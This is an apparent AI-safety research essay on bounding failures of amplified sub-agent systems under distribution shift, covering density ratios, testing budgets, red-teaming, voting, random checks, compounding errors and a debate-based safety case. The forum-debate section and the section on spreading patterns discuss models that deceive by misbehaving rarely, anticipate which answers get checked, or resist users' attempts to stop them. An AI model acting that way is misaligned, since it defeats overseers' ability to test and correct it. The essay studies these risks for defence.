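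This matters because a query could otherwise lead into a set of unusual questions that lead only to one another. For example, 1,000 equally likely questions about an obscure card game might each lead to 16 others from the same 1,000. If no other question leads to them, they have 16 parents each on average, but the bound requires more than 32. The sub-agents could keep splitting questions forever without reaching anything more familiar. In a small-set expander, such a set would have many parents outside it, so ordinary questions would lead there too and the questions in it would no longer be so rare.

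Christiano called this an important question and expected to return to it, but nobody appears to have published a proof that any realistic way of splitting questions has this property. His later essay *Towards formalizing universality* addresses a different problem, whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. It defines "ascription universality", which roughly means that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A group could be universal in this sense and still send its members very unusual queries.

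In related work from robotics, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much worse a robot can perform when its test instructions differ from its training instructions. One term in the bound measures whether the training data covered the robot's current sub-task. Another measures a shift that can remain even if the robot has practised every sub-task. For example, it might have learned to open a drawer and then pick up a cup, and to close a drawer and then pick up a spoon, but never to open a drawer and then pick up a spoon.

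If the error on a sub-task depends only on the robot's situation, its action and that sub-task, the other instructions can be left out when calculating it. This is similar to restricting a sub-agent's view, since an unfamiliar combination of instructions can't confuse a robot that sees only one of them. The situation can still be unfamiliar, perhaps because an open drawer is in the way.

Limiting what a sub-agent sees does not help if its sub-task is missing from training. The paper treats this as a data problem that developers can solve only by adding the missing sub-tasks. They could do this by drawing half of D from sub-queries, although a rare sub-query might still never appear in a finite training set.

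## From similar distributions to a bound on failures

If restricting what sub-agents see does make deployment queries resemble test queries, developers can use their test results to calculate an upper bound on how often the system will fail in deployment. The calculation also shows how closely the queries must match, and how many tests developers would need, for the bound to be useful.

### How the bound works

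Let D(Q) be the probability of a query Q in testing and η(Q) its probability in deployment. Let C be the largest ratio η(Q)/D(Q) over all queries, so that no query is more than C times as likely in deployment as in testing. Christiano calls the logarithm of C the complexity of η relative to D.

Now take any class of failures, for example all the queries that make the model lie to the user, and call it F. The chance that a deployment query belongs to F is the sum of η(Q) over every Q in F. Each term is at most C × D(Q), so

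η(F) ≤ C × D(F)

If the model fails on a query only some of the time, you can multiply each query's term by the model's chance of failing on that query, and the argument still works.

The proof assumes nothing about what is inside the model, so it applies to a neural network as well as a lookup table. It assumes that the model behaves the same way each time it sees the same query. The deployed model must therefore be the one the developers tested, and a model that keeps learning no longer is, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The right answer to each query must also stay the same.

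For the plant app in January, C was 60. The app had misnamed bare branches in 0.6% of all test pictures, so the bound on these errors was 36%, which equalled the actual rate. With errors on leafy plants included, the app failed on 2.6% of test pictures, and multiplying by 60 gives a useless bound of about 155%. The bound helps only with failures that are much rarer in testing than one in C.

Sometimes C is small only if the developers ignore a few odd queries. Suppose η is within total variation distance ε of another distribution for which C holds. In the worst case, the whole difference consists of failures, so the bound becomes C × D(F) + ε.

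If a task takes n sub-agent calls, the chance that at least one fails is at most n times this chance for a single call, because it can't exceed the expected number of failures. This holds even if the failures aren't independent. A corrupted sub-agent may well send strange messages to the others, but every failed task has a first failure, so C only has to cover the queries that arise before that first failure.

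Hiding part of a query can never raise C. Suppose 100 queries differ only in a detail that the sub-agent no longer sees. They become one query, whose probability in both testing and deployment is the sum of the original 100 probabilities. If none of the 100 was more than C times as likely in deployment as in testing, the merged query can't be either. Hiding the detail may also lower C a lot, as it would if the root left Admiral Biscuit out of its question about animals.

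### Query types missing from the tests

Suppose a model gets every lease right except those in Welsh, which it always gets wrong, and D contains no Welsh leases. However many tests the developers draw from D, they will never see a failure. But if 2% of the leases in deployment are in Welsh, the model will fail on that 2%. C is infinite here, as with the plastic ferns, because it involves dividing by the test probability of a Welsh lease, which is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. No formula based on the test results could do better, because a flawless model would produce the same results.

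A finite test set can lack a type of query that D includes. If parrots come up once in a billion test queries and once in 100 million deployment queries, then 100 million tests will probably include no parrots. The density ratio is still only 10, so the bound holds. The developers have learned almost nothing about parrots, but parrots are too rare in deployment to add much to the total.

They can also count a missing type as part of ε if they know how common it is. For a task of 10,000 calls, ε has to be about one in a million to add only one percentage point to the bound. To establish with 95% confidence that a type is this rare, they would need to check about 3 million deployment queries and find none of that type, and they would have to know what to look for.

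Long queries make a small C much harder to achieve. Researchers who compare patients with and without a treatment have a similar problem. They need every kind of patient to have a reasonable chance of being in either group, and they often record more characteristics of each patient to make the comparison fairer. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that a fixed limit on the ratio becomes more demanding as the number of characteristics grows, because it forces the average difference between the groups to shrink.

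Suppose each word in a query can be up to 10% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the words before it. These factors multiply, so a ten-word query can be 2.6 times as likely in deployment, and a 100-word query nearly 14,000 times as likely. The bound could therefore be useful for a sub-agent that reads a single clause but not for one that reads the whole lease.

### What the theory of covariate shift adds

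Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in how often different inputs occur while the relationship between inputs and right answers stays the same. Much of their work on it concerns how well a model can learn from one distribution when its users will judge it on another, which is a harder problem than testing a finished model.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyse kernel ridge regression, which fits a function to noisy data and penalises irregularity. They assume that the density ratio never exceeds a number B, which plays the same role as C. The noise term in their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to B if the target accuracy is fixed. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. To use the method, developers need to know only an upper limit on the density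 ratio, as with the bound on failures.

According to *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023), if the ratio is at most B, then n training examples are at least as useful as n/B examples from the deployment distribution. The bound on failures scales the same way. If C is 10, then 100 million tests give as much assurance as 10 million tests on deployment queries.

A developer who knows the individual ratios can do better by weighting the test results, a method called importance weighting that Ma and colleagues trace to the statistician Shimodaira. Each result counts η(Q)/D(Q) times, so a picture of bare branches counts 60 times and a leafy one 0.4 times. The weighted error rate is 36.8%, the correct figure for January, although none of the test pictures are from January.

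The drawback is that a few results can dominate the estimate. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, ten pictures of bare branches would almost entirely determine it. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri point out simple cases where the technique fails. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a weighted classifier will converge only if the average squared weight is finite, and it needs more data the further apart the distributions are. Weighting also can't reveal a failure that never occurred in testing, because zero failures give an estimate of zero whatever the weights are.

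Ma and colleagues also study a weaker condition, which limits the average squared ratio but allows a few individual ratios to be enormous. This may be enough for a model's typical error, but it is too weak for rare failures. Suppose one dangerous type of query has a probability of 10⁻⁸ in testing and 10⁻⁴ in deployment, and everything else is practically unchanged. The average squared ratio is only about 2, compared with 1 for identical distributions. Yet 100 million random tests have a 37% chance of missing this type, while a task of 10,000 calls would include it once on average.

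### How many tests the bound requires

If a model fails on a fraction p of test queries, it has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of passing all N independent tests. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 100 million tests without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate on the test distribution is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. A single failure would raise that limit to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The table applies the bound to a task of 10,000 calls. The values of C and ε are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a system of this kind.

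| Tests, all passed | C | ε | Most failures per call | Greatest chance of a failure per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3% |
| 2 million | 10 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
| 2 million | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| 2 million | 100 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | No useful limit |

The lease question used only 129 sub-agents, so 2 million tests and a C of 10 would limit its chance of failure to about 0.2%. Deep trees need many more tests. Even with 100 million, the bound is about 31% for a task that runs all of the roughly one million queries at the bottom of a five-level, 16-way tree. Further splitting therefore lowers the bound only if it reduces C faster than it increases the number of calls.

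Christiano estimated that one person writing a test query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. At that rate, they would need 50 years to reach 100 million.

He expected to shorten this by searching for attacks deliberately. He suspected that with a little selection, testers would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. A year's work by ten people would then be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. He concluded that it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. Dedicated red teams, which try to break the system, could do this alongside training data collection.

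That conclusion depends heavily on how much selecting the tests helps, which is a guess. The 95% figure follows from arithmetic alone if the tests are random, but if they are selected, it holds only if the testers are 50 times better than chance at finding whatever failures exist. They are probably worst at finding the kinds of failures that nobody has thought of.

Testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. If they overlook half of all failures at random, the limit doubles. If they always overlook a certain kind of failure, the tests provide no evidence about it. A restricted view should help, because a person can judge a reply to a ten-word query more easily than a report on a whole lease.

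### Why redundancy doesn't stop attacks

Engineers often build reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies and taking a vote. Christiano calls the equivalent for AI systems reliability amplification. In his basic scheme, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most popular.

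If each of three agents independently goes wrong with probability p, the probability that at least two go wrong is about 3p². In the best case, two good agents can always recognise a bad proposal from the third, so the failure rate falls from p to about 3p². With 2 million tests and a C of 10, the upper limit on p is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which allows up to a 15% chance of failure over 10,000 calls. With three independent agents on every call, that chance would fall below one in 100,000.

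Christiano didn't expect to reach the best case every time. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents can't agree on which answers are good, voting may never reduce the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need similar abilities, because a much cleverer bad agent could win the argument. When a task takes many steps, they have to agree on a plan as well, or the group will depend on whichever agent's plan it followed first.

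Christiano's scheme also assumes that a good agent is good on every input, so it isn't designed to deal with attacks. An attack would defeat all three copies, so the 15% limit doesn't change. Voting can even increase errors. If each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three independent copies will be wrong about 65% of the time.

Developers can distinguish the two kinds of failure by giving the model the same query many times. But the density-ratio bound covers both, because it applies to failures whatever their cause. This is one reason to put so much effort into making queries typical instead of just adding more copies.

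People who combine several safety techniques face a similar question. Each technique is likely to fail in certain conditions, and in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques fail independently or in the same conditions.

### Random checks while the system is in use

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano tried to find a way to use neural networks without ever exposing them to distribution shift. Suppose you have data about the last few years and want forecasts for the next few. The usual approach is to train a network on the old data and apply it to the new questions. The forecasts then depend on how the network generalises, which may be nothing like how a sensible person would.

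Christiano proposes instead that people study the old data and forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions. The network learns to imitate those forecasts and then answers the rest. The people generalize from the old data to the new questions, and the network only sees questions from the distribution it trained on, so C is 1 for the network.

If there is too much old data for anyone to read, the system also searches for a few pages of background assumptions, which Christiano calls Z, that are plausible and fit the old data well. People judge how plausible Z is and use it to predict one case at a time. Christiano hoped to exceed human ability by using amplification or debate to work with a much larger Z. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

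In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a network could still cause a catastrophe. Suppose it trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from deployment, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving such an answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one during deployment.

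Christiano agreed that his scheme gives only "a bound on average quality", and that failures too rare to appear in training would need another remedy. He thought the scheme was still progress, because without it developers might not even know which answers were good. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo. He thought training on samples from the deployment distribution helps a lot, but with limited data could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some of the time.

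Hubinger added, in a separate reply to Christiano, that if validation queries (the ones developers hold back for testing) and deployment queries come from the same distribution, performance on the first predicts performance on the second. Developers can then use the rate of catastrophic behaviour in validation to bound the rate in deployment. Without that similarity, they depend on how the model generalises, which can turn out well but isn't guaranteed to. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text from the web and proved quite good at running a fantasy game.

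Hubinger doubted that training and deployment could ever be exactly alike, since a model might find some clue to which one it was in. He thought the real advantage of Christiano's scheme was what he called verifiability. A person with access to Z can check any of the network's answers, even after release. If the developers check a random selection of answers, they get a representative sample of how the model behaves in use.

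He thought this was harder in iterated amplification. Checking an answer properly might need a whole tree of people, which would be far too much work. It takes less work to compare the model with an overseer who relies on that same model. A restricted view eases the problem at the bottom of the tree, where a person can read a single clause and answer directly, but checking the root's answer is as hard as before.

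Rohin Shah, lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, wasn't convinced that verifiability was a new idea. He argued that it faced the same obstacles as making the distributions identical, and some others. For example, a model might predict which answers the developers would check, or people might give different answers when they were hungry. Hubinger replied that true randomness shouldn't be hard to get, and that the checker could reject an answer whose justification depended on the time or on someone's mood.

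Shah then asked how random checking differed from ordinary validation. He thought Hubinger was just splitting the deployment queries at random into some to check and some to trust, then applying the standard theorem, and he didn't see why this needed a new name. Hubinger answered that the checked queries have to resemble the trusted ones, but neither has to resemble the training data. Shah accepted this and added that developers still want training data to resemble validation data, because that makes the model do well in validation. Hubinger agreed with Shah's summary that similarity between training and validation is about capabilities, while similarity between validation and deployment is about safety.

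Hubinger also wanted to let a person approve an answer based on the model's justification, without working out the answer independently. Shah pointed out that this assumes whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that debate and some forms of amplification already rely on similar assumptions, and they didn't settle the question.

Shah's distinction matters for restricted views because the bound on failures requires only the second kind of similarity. Developers could train a model on anything, provided that they test it on queries resembling those in use. Checking randomly chosen calls in deployment is the simplest way to get such queries. It also makes C equal to 1, so developers wouldn't have to estimate it. If ten people checked 2 million such calls over a year and found no failures, the bound would be about 1.5% per 10,000-call task, compared with 15%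 for the same number of advance tests with a C of 10.

However, the system would already have acted on many of its answers by the time anyone checked them. The results also apply only to the period sampled. Random checks could replace advance testing only for failures that people can fix afterwards.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often a system fails over some distribution of queries, while a worst-case guarantee rules out certain failures on every query the system could receive. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem in a similar way. One part is scalable oversight, which provides a good enough training signal for the model to do well on average. The other is making sure the model never does anything catastrophic.

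The density-ratio bound is an average-case guarantee. A limit of 0.3% per task may be low enough if each failure means one bad piece of advice about a lease, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure could be disastrous. The expected number of failures could reach about one after 333 tasks, and a popular system might run that many in a few seconds.

The same test results can also support a kind of worst-case guarantee. If all the failures together have a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ under D, no query with a higher probability than that can be an attack. In Christiano's terms, every attack must have a complexity of at least 25 bits, measured against D. So if the developers could keep every sub-agent's query below 25 bits, they could be 95% confident that no sub-agent would see an attack, whatever the user typed. They would not need to know C or what users would ask.

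Random failures would remain possible. A query with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ could fail 1% of the time without violating the limit. Redundancy could help with such failures, so testing and voting work well together if the queries are common enough.

But probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 33 million different queries can be common enough to qualify. Telling that many queries apart takes about 25 bits, which by Saunders's generous conversion is about ten words of typical English. The developers would also need to know the probability of each query, which is feasible if sub-agents choose their questions from a fixed menu but very difficult if they write freely.

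With a set that small, the developers could instead test every permitted query by going through the list in order. This would take the same 500 person-years as testing 100 million random draws, which would miss about 37% of the 100 million queries if all were equally likely to be drawn. If the model always gives the same reply to the same query, the developers would then have a worst-case guarantee on every individual reply, though not on the group as a whole.

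## How queries still change as the system grows stronger

Developers who can't test every permitted query have to test a sample, but the distribution of queries changes whenever they retrain the model. This is because a sub-agent mostly reads text written by other sub-agents, and a stronger model asks different questions and gives different replies. The queries can therefore change even if users keep sending the same leases.

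### What a restricted view holds fixed

| Part of the query | Who writes it | What the restriction fixes | What retraining can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developers | The exact wording | Nothing |
| The question | The sub-agent that delegated it | Its length, or its wording if there is a fixed menu | Which questions come up, and how often |
| The text supplied | Usually the user | How much a sub-agent can read | Which passages sub-agents choose to open |
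| Returned answers | Other sub-agents | Their length, or the set of permitted replies | What they contain, and how often each reply occurs |

Even when the set of possible questions and replies is fixed, how often each one occurs can change. Suppose clause 41 of another 64-clause lease forbids barking at night. The old model overlooks it and finds only clause 23, so 57 splitters receive "none" twice and six receive one pointer and one "none". After retraining, the model finds both clauses. Now 52 splitters receive "none" twice, ten receive one pointer and one "none", and the one at the top of the tree receives two pointers. The query with two pointers never came up on this lease with the old model, and it comes up now only because the checkers have improved.

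If sub-agents can reply in their own words, the change can be much larger. A stronger interpreter might add that the landlord needs a good reason to refuse consent. The root then has to handle a legal qualification that may never have come up in testing.

### Changing replies in the 2018 experiments

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, H′, the model that learns to split questions as H does, also had a restricted view. A problem could include dozens of facts, such as where a shuffle sends each of 64 items, but H′ read only a short series of questions and answers.

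The inputs to H′ were still non-stationary, meaning that their distribution kept changing during training. Early on, X often gave H useless replies, which filled the transcripts. In the shortest-path task, H returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent. As X improved, H′ needed to know less about handling useless replies and more about combining good ones, so the developers had to keep updating it.

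The developers also slowed the changes down by having the copies of X that helped H′ use an average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches of training data, instead of the latest one. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. But the developers also made X's questions harder whenever it reached 85% accuracy, and its accuracy dropped after each increase.

### How small errors compound

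Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that developers usually treat the training and test inputs as coming from the same distribution, although the learner's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose a car learns to steer from a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it gets a view that was not in its examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

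*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound for a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that the expert encounters, its expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the learner's chance of making any mistake is at most about Tε, and its first mistake can spoil up to T steps if it never recovers.

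With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. Ross and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees only its own previous prediction. Their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 for 100 unconnected predictions with the same error rate.

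The bound falls to uTε if an expert corrects the learner in situations the learner itself reaches. Here ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the bound is 0.1 if u is 1, and 0.5 if u is 5 because recovery takes a few steps. But if one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as high as 100 and the bound is 10 again.

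Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner starts by copying the expert's demonstrations. Then it attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

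Its guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, so the proof does not apply directly to neural networks. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to T with unlimited attempts per round, or to T² with only a few. The bound is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations collected, which could be well above 0.001.

Learners don't always need this kind of correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that see only recorded demonstrations and train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises assigning low probability to the expert's actions. It proves that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to T rather than T². The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one policy for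 every step and can match the expert exactly.

An amplified overseer is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. People rarely word an answer the same way twice, and Christiano suggested random wording as a defence against attacks. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert's responses vary, T² growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. X may also be unable to match its overseer exactly, especially while the overseer keeps improving.

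### From a sequence to a tree of sub-agents

A mistake in a tree can disturb only the sub-agents that read its consequences, whereas an early mistake in a sequence can disturb every later step. The lease question used 129 sub-agents, but a checker's reply passes through only six splitters before it reaches the root, which may then send it to the interpreter. Mistakes passed down the tree can spread further. If the root words its question strangely and the splitters repeat that wording, all 127 sub-agents that search the lease will get an unfamiliar query.

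A fixed menu prevents this. A checker that misses clause 23 replies "none", and the splitter above it may then see the most common query in the tree. The final answer is wrong and may mislead the tenant, but the mistake doesn't make another one more likely. If each sub-agent errs 0.1% of the time on these familiar queries, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.13, in line with the Tε bound.

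Errors can also build up across rounds of training, because X learns from answers that earlier versions of X helped to produce. In the shuffling task, each long question depends on two shorter ones. Suppose that imitation adds an error of 0.1% each time and that a wrong answer to either shorter question makes the result wrong. The error rate could then be 0.1% on the shortest questions and 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1% on successively longer ones. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which the overseer at each level was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below.

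Iterated amplification already includes some of the correction that DAgger provides. H works with the current X, so the transcripts show H′ how to respond to the replies X now gives. But H also wrote the earlier sub-questions in each transcript, while H′ has to continue from its own, which may be worse. The transcripts don't show what H would do from there, so developers could ask H to continue some of the conversations that H′ began.

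### Mistakes that a model reads back

A language model working through a long task can usually see its previous answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether seeing its own mistakes leads a model to make more. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

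Longer inputs alone could have caused this, so the researchers replaced the earlier turns with a made-up history whose error rate they controlled. They scored each new total against the one before it, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total was marked correct. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

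Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were an exception. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model without this reasoning did better when it was shown only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it was shown, the better it did. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, since some made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

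The benefit of a short history is direct evidence for starting each sub-agent afresh. However, this task suits the approach unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs to remember. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled this effect, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

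A fresh start may also remove influences unrelated to mistakes. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's previous answer and measured how much this shifted its answer to a different question. The conversation contained no instruction to be consistent.

But a sub-agent with no history still reads replies from others, and those can be wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to the problem they were about to solve. Across 11 models and eight kinds of task, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing a single wrong solution. The stronger GPT-5 lost about six points on one set and less than one on another. Models generally still did worse even when the instructions said the solution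 was incorrect.

This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning solves the problem. The difference may be that Sinha and colleagues showed models wrong answers to earlier steps, while Cheng and colleagues showed them wrong attempts at the same problem. Many of those attempts came from other models, much as the replies a sub-agent receives come from other copies. In a number puzzle that let the researchers measure similarity, the new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure. A bare "none" has no structure to copy, so short replies may be safer than full explanations, though neither experiment tested this.

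Good results on clean queries may not carry over to queries that contain mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem with and without earlier errors in view. For Google's Gemma2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two errors and about zero after ten, by which point its accuracy without errors did not help predict which problems it would still solve. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73 after two errors. Developers should therefore include faulty replies in their tests, in roughly the proportions the current model produces.

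A model often still reaches the right answer after one mistake in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered a step in a model's correct reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer 28% of the time. It explicitly corrected the error 27% of the time, and in the other 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

### Messages that spread through the group

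Christiano worries that even if every sub-agent behaves well, the group may select for patterns that spread well. Suppose that replies containing the phrase "all sources agree" are slightly more likely to persuade the sub-agent above, which then repeats the phrase. The phrase will appear in more final answers than its accuracy justifies. X trains on those answers, so the next version will use the phrase more often, even if no sub-agent intends this.

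Small advantages can compound quickly. If a phrase starts in one reply in 10,000 and becomes 50% more common with each round of training, it will appear in about one reply in 170 after ten rounds. The density ratio for queries containing a reply with that phrase, relative to first-round tests, is then about 58, so the bound on the failure rate would be at least 58 times the rate in those tests.

A misleading phrase is a mild example. Christiano is more worried that some patterns could become complex enough to pursue their own goals and resist correction. He gives no example of how this would happen and calls the subject complicated and confusing. He thinks the problem can probably be solved by making groups more reliable and harder to attack, using the same techniques as for individuals, but says researchers lack the tools to analyse it.

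A restricted view leaves less room for such patterns. The phrase can't spread among splitters that may reply only with "none" or a pointer. But a pattern could also consist of a series of ordinary questions. Christiano describes a group that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour would best serve those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they could make the system pursue its estimate of the user's values even when the user tries to stop it. He considers this a separate concern from selection, and checking whether individual queries are typical wouldn't reveal it.

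### Continued training while the system is in use

One remedy is to apply the idea behind DAgger after release. The developers take a random sample of the queries that sub-agents are receiving, ask the overseer for the right answers, add the queries and answers to the training data, and retrain X. If they score X's own answers to these queries before retraining, they can also use the sample to check the system.

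Training on artificial errors prepares models poorly for correcting their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. Performance didn't improve significantly even on simple tasks. The artificial errors differed from the models' own, and models that detected their own mistakes often repeated them.

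Labelling real queries takes time. If retraining creates a new type of query that accounts for one call in 100,000, the developers would need a random sample of about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of including it at least once. At 30 seconds per query, the pace that Christiano assumed for writing tests, ten people would need about eight weeks to label the sample. Meanwhile, nearly one in ten tasks of 10,000 calls would contain such a query. Queries near the root would take much longer to label.

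After retraining, the developers can reuse the old test queries and their correct answers, but they have to run the tests again. A restricted view makes this easier because a program can compare an answer such as "none" with the correct one, so people only have to check the differences. If the new model produces new queries, the developers have to sample queries again.

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) explains when such delays are acceptable. It calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that developers can correct bad behaviour before it does serious damage. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, L the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T now the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, relative to an aligned model, from growing faster than ρL√T. The average loss per decision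 then shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

Ignoring constant factors, a delay of L = 10 limits the average loss over a million decisions to 1% of ρ. If L is 1,000, the limit is ρ itself, which guarantees nothing. A busy system could make far more than 1,000 decisions during eight weeks of labelling.

Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training signal, and his proof works only for convex losses. He expects neural networks to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster if the situation gets worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

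### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make continued training an essential part of the safety case. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset everything.

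The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; playing well means giving correct answers except in a small fraction ε′ of cases; the error rate will stay below a fixed limit during deployment; and mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the claim about use, the system holds a debate about every answer and action, for example on whether it is the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. Deployment queries therefore don't have to resemble training queries. The developers check the finished paper more thoroughly and accept it only if it passes a series of debates. This avoids the gaps in a random sample, but it requires evaluating everything the agent does.

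Retraining can't remove mistakes that the debate fails to catch. Buhl and colleagues add a term ρε′T to Christiano's bound to account for these. If ε′ is 0.001, a million decisions could include 1,000 bad ones, and the argument treats each as though a skilled adversary had chosen it. The last claim therefore has to be that the agent couldn't do serious damage with the mistakes available to it. Continued training could weaken that claim, because a more capable agent could do the same damage with fewer bad actions.

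Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when a single action could be disastrous, because retraining afterwards would be too late. They suggest that developers might apply similar training to possible actions before the agent takes any of them. Even for low-stakes uses, they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues do make training during use part of their argument, but they say less about how developers would respond if that training stopped working.

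Three of its four authors later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human judgement is systematically wrong on some research tasks. Training a model to win human approval on these tasks leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

Splitting a task into smaller parts can make each label easier to get right, but someone still has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error. Suppose 100 copies of one model check different parts of a safety report and all make the same false assumption. A sub-agent that reads only their short verdicts could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

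## What experiments with small-context models show

If restricting what sub-agents see keeps their queries similar to those in training, a system trained on small tasks should also handle much larger ones, because a larger task would mostly mean more queries of the same kinds. Several research groups have built systems whose sub-agents see very little. Their results suggest which queries stay the same as tasks grow and which change, although none of the groups set out to test Christiano's argument about typical queries.

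### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five toy tasks: working out the result of a repeated shuffle, finding shortest paths, evaluating variables defined in terms of one another, summing a function over every input that matches a pattern, and finding the label attached to a group of connected points. The model learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers.

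These experiments show that a model can learn from an overseer who never sees the whole problem, but they don't show whether the model could handle larger problems than it trained on. Only H and H′ had a restricted view. The model X read every fact in the problem, up to 128 of them. Training and testing both covered problem sizes from 8 to 64, with a third of the test questions at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between.

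### Programs that researchers could check completely

A year earlier, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) had come much closer to the lookup-table ideal in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. They trained a small neural network to run ordinary algorithms, such as adding long numbers and sorting lists. At each step, the network receives a few values and selects the next subprogram to run. Its internal memory is blank at the start of each subprogram.

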